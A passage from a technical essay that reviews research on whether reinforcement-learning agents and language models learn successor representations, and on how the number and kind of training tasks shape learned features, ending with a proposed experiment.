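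A fair test of M would require the model to answer immediately, from a walk rather than a written list of links. Each graph would need reward changes, link changes and changes that don't affect the best choice. Demonstrations on other graphs could show the model the task, as they did for the fruit grids, but they would have to include all three kinds of change. Otherwise, the model might just learn to switch its answer. Some commercial models would be harder to test because their reasoning can't be turned off completely. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a minimum of 128 reasoning tokens, more than enough to write out a route through six rooms.

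## Whether training on more tasks produces more of this structure

If training on varied tasks encourages successor representations, language models should be among the networks most likely to have them, because they train on far more kinds of task than any maze agent. There is a good mathematical argument for expecting this effect in agents that predict values under many rewards, but it relies on conditions that sequence models rarely meet. Experiments that varied the number of training tasks have measured other kinds of structure.

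### Many rewards under one policy

Suppose an agent follows one policy in one environment and has to predict the value of every state under many different rewards. Its network describes each state by K features and computes each value as a weighted sum of them. For a reward r, the correct values are Mr. Call the network's closest possible approximation ΠMr, where Π projects onto the patterns that the features can produce. The squared error is

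‖Mr − ΠMr‖² = rᵀMᵀ(I − Π)Mr

If the rewards in different states are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, averaging over all rewards gives

average error = trace(MᵀM) − trace(MᵀΠM)

where the trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. The features affect only the last term. That term is largest when they span the top K left singular vectors of M, which are the patterns over states that M amplifies most. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, give a proof along these lines.

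The number of tasks matters because a single reward requires only one feature, the value function itself. Once there are more rewards than features, the network may only be able to approximate the value functions, and with enough varied rewards, the features that approximate them best approach the leading directions of M. Further rewards should then change little. The kind of reward matters too. If rewards appear only at dead ends, the features need to cover only the columns of M for those states.

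The table applies this to an unbiased walk on a ring of ten states with γ = 0.9. It gives the share of the average squared target that the smoothest patterns capture, first for long-run values and then for the expected reward one step ahead.

| Number of smoothest patterns | Long-run values, Mr | Reward one step ahead, Pr |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 20% |
| 3 | 95% | 46% |
| 5 | 98% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

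Long-run values depend on smooth features much more strongly than one-step predictions do. But three features capture 95%, so a network trained this way could do well with a blurred version of M.

### Whether training finds the best features

Lyle and Rowland also studied TD learning with many output heads that share the same features, where each head predicts values for its own random reward. They prove that as the number of heads goes to infinity, the features converge to M times a random matrix, so each feature becomes the value function of some random reward. The proof assumes a single policy, features that can change freely for each state, and head weights fixed at their random starting values.

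The last assumption is important. In a simulation with 20 heads, no rewards and a four-room grid of 105 states, the heads' weights could change during training. The plotted feature first came to resemble a smooth eigenvector of P, then turned into the roughest one, to which M gives the least weight.

The researchers then added heads for random rewards to Double DQN, a standard game-playing agent, and tested it on five Atari games and a version of Pong that hid the negative rewards. The agent generally did well where rewards were rare, notably in Montezuma's Revenge. It also improved in games with frequent rewards, though its results in Seaquest were unstable. The researchers measured the agents' scores but didn't compare their features with M. The added heads also learned discounted sums of future features directly, so training them taught the network something close to successor features.

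The learning rule also affects the result. Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, compare two ways of training features when there is one reward per state. Training on observed long-run reward totals gives the top singular vectors of the successor representation M, while TD learning tends towards the leading eigenvectors of the transition matrix P. The two results agree when P is symmetric. In a cycle of three states, each leading to the next, TD learning with two features never settles.

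### When policies, labels and mazes change

A capable agent changes its policy when the reward changes, so the values it has to predict come from a different M for each task. Lyle and Rowland extend their theory to heads that predict the values of different policies, and find that the shared features reflect the average policy. Suppose half the policies at the earlier fork go to B and half go to D. The average policy chooses each with probability 0.5, so its M has an entry of 0.45 for D, although each individual policy's entry is either 0 or 0.9. With heads for every possible deterministic policy, the average policy moves at random.

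Lyle and Rowland also tested how well features carry over between policies, using a chain of 30 states. They computed the four leading features of M for each policy in a sequence of improving policies. The further apart two policies were in the sequence, the worse one policy's features fitted the other's values.

Sequence models often train on action labels or next tokens, and predicting these doesn't require values. The argument also assumes that every task has the same transitions. If each task has its own maze, the weights can't store one M that fits them all. The averaging calculation suggests that shared features wouldn't capture any one maze either. If every task puts the same words in new random positions, the average transition matrix treats all pairs of different words alike. The network would need to learn a procedure for computing M from the prompt. Training on varied tasks can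 encourage such procedures, as it did in the value-predicting transformers that Wang, Blaser and colleagues trained, but those transformers had a long-run training target.

### What an agent with many goals must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result that doesn't depend on how an agent was trained. They consider a finite environment in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. A goal of depth n is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving any such goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An outside observer can then use the agent's choices to estimate the probability P of any transition after any action, with an error of at most

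√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. For example, the agent might have to choose between trying an action 100 times and getting a certain outcome at most 30 times, or getting it more than 30 times. The observer varies the threshold of 30 until the agent switches its choice, which shows roughly how likely the outcome is. For a perfect agent with goals of depth 51, the bound on the error in this estimate is 0.1 when the transition has a probability of 50%. When the probability is 1%, the bound is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so even this agent might have learned nothing about such a rare transition.

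Goal depth matters more here than the number of tasks. The proof needs only n well-chosen goals, but the choices of an agent that cares only about immediate outcomes reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to both conditions and shows that goals built from only two different subgoals are enough.

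Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered probabilities became more accurate as the agents mastered deeper goals, even though every agent failed completely on some goals.

None of this shows that the agent has a successor representation. The observer could choose a policy, combine the recovered probabilities into that policy's P and compute M, but the agent may never have done so. The theorem is about behaviour and doesn't show what the agent's activations contain. Richens and colleagues also say that the theorem proves a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

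A single M would in fact be too little for such an agent, because it doesn't separate the effects of individual actions.

### What the learning objective favours

*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* provides evidence that networks trained to choose actions organise states differently from those trained to predict values. Two agents, DQN and PPO, learned to solve a maze with six successive two-way choices and one goal. DQN learned the values of actions, while PPO mainly adjusted its action probabilities directly. Their networks had the same design except for the output heads.

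The researchers then compared the networks' vectors for pairs of positions. DQN gave similar vectors to positions with equivalent roles in the maze, such as matching dead ends on a branch away from the goal, while PPO gave similar vectors to positions with the same best move. Of all pairs, 2.4% had equivalent roles and 30% had the same best move. Only 5% of the pairs with the same best move also had equivalent roles, so overlap between the two groups can't explain PPO's pattern.

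DQN and PPO also collect their training data differently. To separate the effect of data collection from that of the learning objective, the researchers trained a third agent, SARSA, on a smaller labyrinth. SARSA learns values, as DQN does, but learns from its current behaviour, as PPO does. Its representations resembled DQN's, which suggests that the objective was responsible for the difference between DQN and PPO.

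Value learning did not bring DQN's representation closer to M in every respect. Two matching dead ends have the same value if the reward is elsewhere, but their rows of M differ because each row has a large entry for its own state. Giving the dead ends similar vectors therefore makes them harder to tell apart than they are in M. By the many-rewards argument, this could happen with a single goal, but placing rewards at each dead end in turn should push the vectors apart. The researchers didn't vary the number of goals, and they list successor representations among the methods they left unexplored.

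They also trained agents on one of three Atari games for 10 million steps before moving them to another. DQN agents that switched games scored higher than those trained only on the second game in five of the six pairings, though by only 0.01 in one. PPO agents that switched scored higher in one pairing. Many of the differences were small compared with the spread of scores, and DQN's largest change was a loss of 5.89 points when it moved from Space Invaders to Pong.

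In the language-model experiment, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, like PPO, grouped positions by best move in all six text formats used to describe the 15-position labyrinth. When the prompt included a text drawing of the labyrinth, the model also represented equivalent positions similarly. This similarity was weaker when the prompt listed the labyrinth's links in order from the start, and it did not appear when the researchers shuffled the same list. The model may therefore have picked up some of this structure from the arrangement of the text. Since the experiment changed the prompts and not the training, it can't show what more varied training would do.

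### Experiments that vary the number of tasks

Some effects of task variety are abrupt. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) trained transformers on different numbers of regression problems. Networks trained on up to about 64 problems made nearly optimal predictions for those problems, but only networks trained on sufficiently more could solve new ones. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds the same kind of transition when the training problems share a structure.

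Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, ran a similar experiment with sequences of states. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from between 4 and 2,048 Markov chains, each with its own transition matrix over the same ten states. Networks trained on few chains learned to identify which ones fitted the prompt and use their memorised transition probabilities. Networks trained on more than about 64 chains estimated the probabilities from the prompt, which also worked for new chains. The researchers could reconstruct the transition matrices from the neurons of the networks that memorised them, but not from those of the networks that estimated probabilities from the prompt.

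So training on more chains produced less stored knowledge of particular chains and more inference from the prompt. In both cases the knowledge concerned one-step transitions, and the researchers didn't look for M. The threshold also depended on the network, and one four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before it inferred new transition probabilities from the prompt. When trained on 64 chains, the original network learned to infer these probabilities but gradually returned to using memorised ones with further training.

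More tasks can also make a network's map of the world more prominent. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026), transformers answered questions about 5,075 real cities without receiving their coordinates. The seven tasks included giving distances, angles and areas. Networks trained on different single tasks arranged the cities differently. Those trained on two or three tasks arranged them much more similarly, even if they shared no task. Their average kernel alignment levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers. With all seven tasks, the world map appeared in the leading principal components.

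A linear probe could recover the coordinates from most of the single-task networks, so the extra tasks mainly changed how visible the map was. The cities also have positions but no transitions or policy, so there is no M to learn. The tasks didn't all use the map in the same way, either. When Park taught the seven-task network about 100 invented cities using only distance questions, the network couldn't use those cities in the other tasks. Teaching them through angle questions worked much better.

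In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on between 1 and 16 tasks about integers or permutations. They then tested how well a linear probe could recover properties the networks had never been trained on.

| Training tasks | R² for integers | R² for permutations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.207 |
| 8 | Between the other two | 0.308 |
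| 16 | 0.371 | 0.301 |

An untrained network scored 0.215 on permutations, so training on a single task added nothing to that score, and training on 16 tasks added less than 0.09. Every network trained for the same number of steps, so networks with more tasks trained less on each.

The choice of tasks could matter more than their number. Meng and colleagues gave the integer networks 20 examples of a new task, subtracting one from a number. The network trained on eight tasks, including adding one, got 72% right. Without that related task, accuracy was 17%, and the network trained on all 16 tasks got 21%. By analogy, training on many text tasks might do little to improve long-range prediction unless some of those tasks depend on it.

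*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the many-rewards argument, because one of its agents learned values by TD. The agents moved around a grid and combined objects to make a target object. When agents trained on more layouts, sets of objects or recipes, their success rate at the start of a new task was closer to its previous level, and the value-learning agent made smaller TD errors. Over a longer series of task changes, however, agents with very varied training reached a plateau on new tasks. The researchers measured success and prediction error but did not examine internal representations, so several kinds of structure could have produced the better predictions.

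### A direct test

No published experiment appears to have measured how closely a network's activations match M as the number of training tasks increases. The difference between the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama in the two-step game doesn't show the effect of more tasks, because those models differ mainly in size. Fang and Rajan trained their transformer on many mazes, but testing the effect of variety would also require training copies on only a few.

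Such an experiment should vary the number of rewards, policies and graphs separately. Adding rewards under one policy should make the features match the leading directions of M more closely, until there are many more rewards than features. Adding policies should move the features towards those for the average policy. Adding graphs should help only if the network learns to compute M from its prompt.

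The training target should also vary, with some copies predicting values, some the best action and some only the next state. The value-trained copies would show whether the measurement can detect M when training has practically taught it. If the copies trained only on next states match M more closely as the number of tasks grows, that would be far stronger evidence that M emerges.

The researchers would then run the stricter tests for M on each copy, using biased walks on new graphs and an untrained network for comparison. They would need to run the experiment twice, once with equal total training and once with equal training per task. They should also compare networks that predict the next state equally well, because a more accurate estimate of P could improve the probe's reconstruction of M even if the network never adds up future visits.
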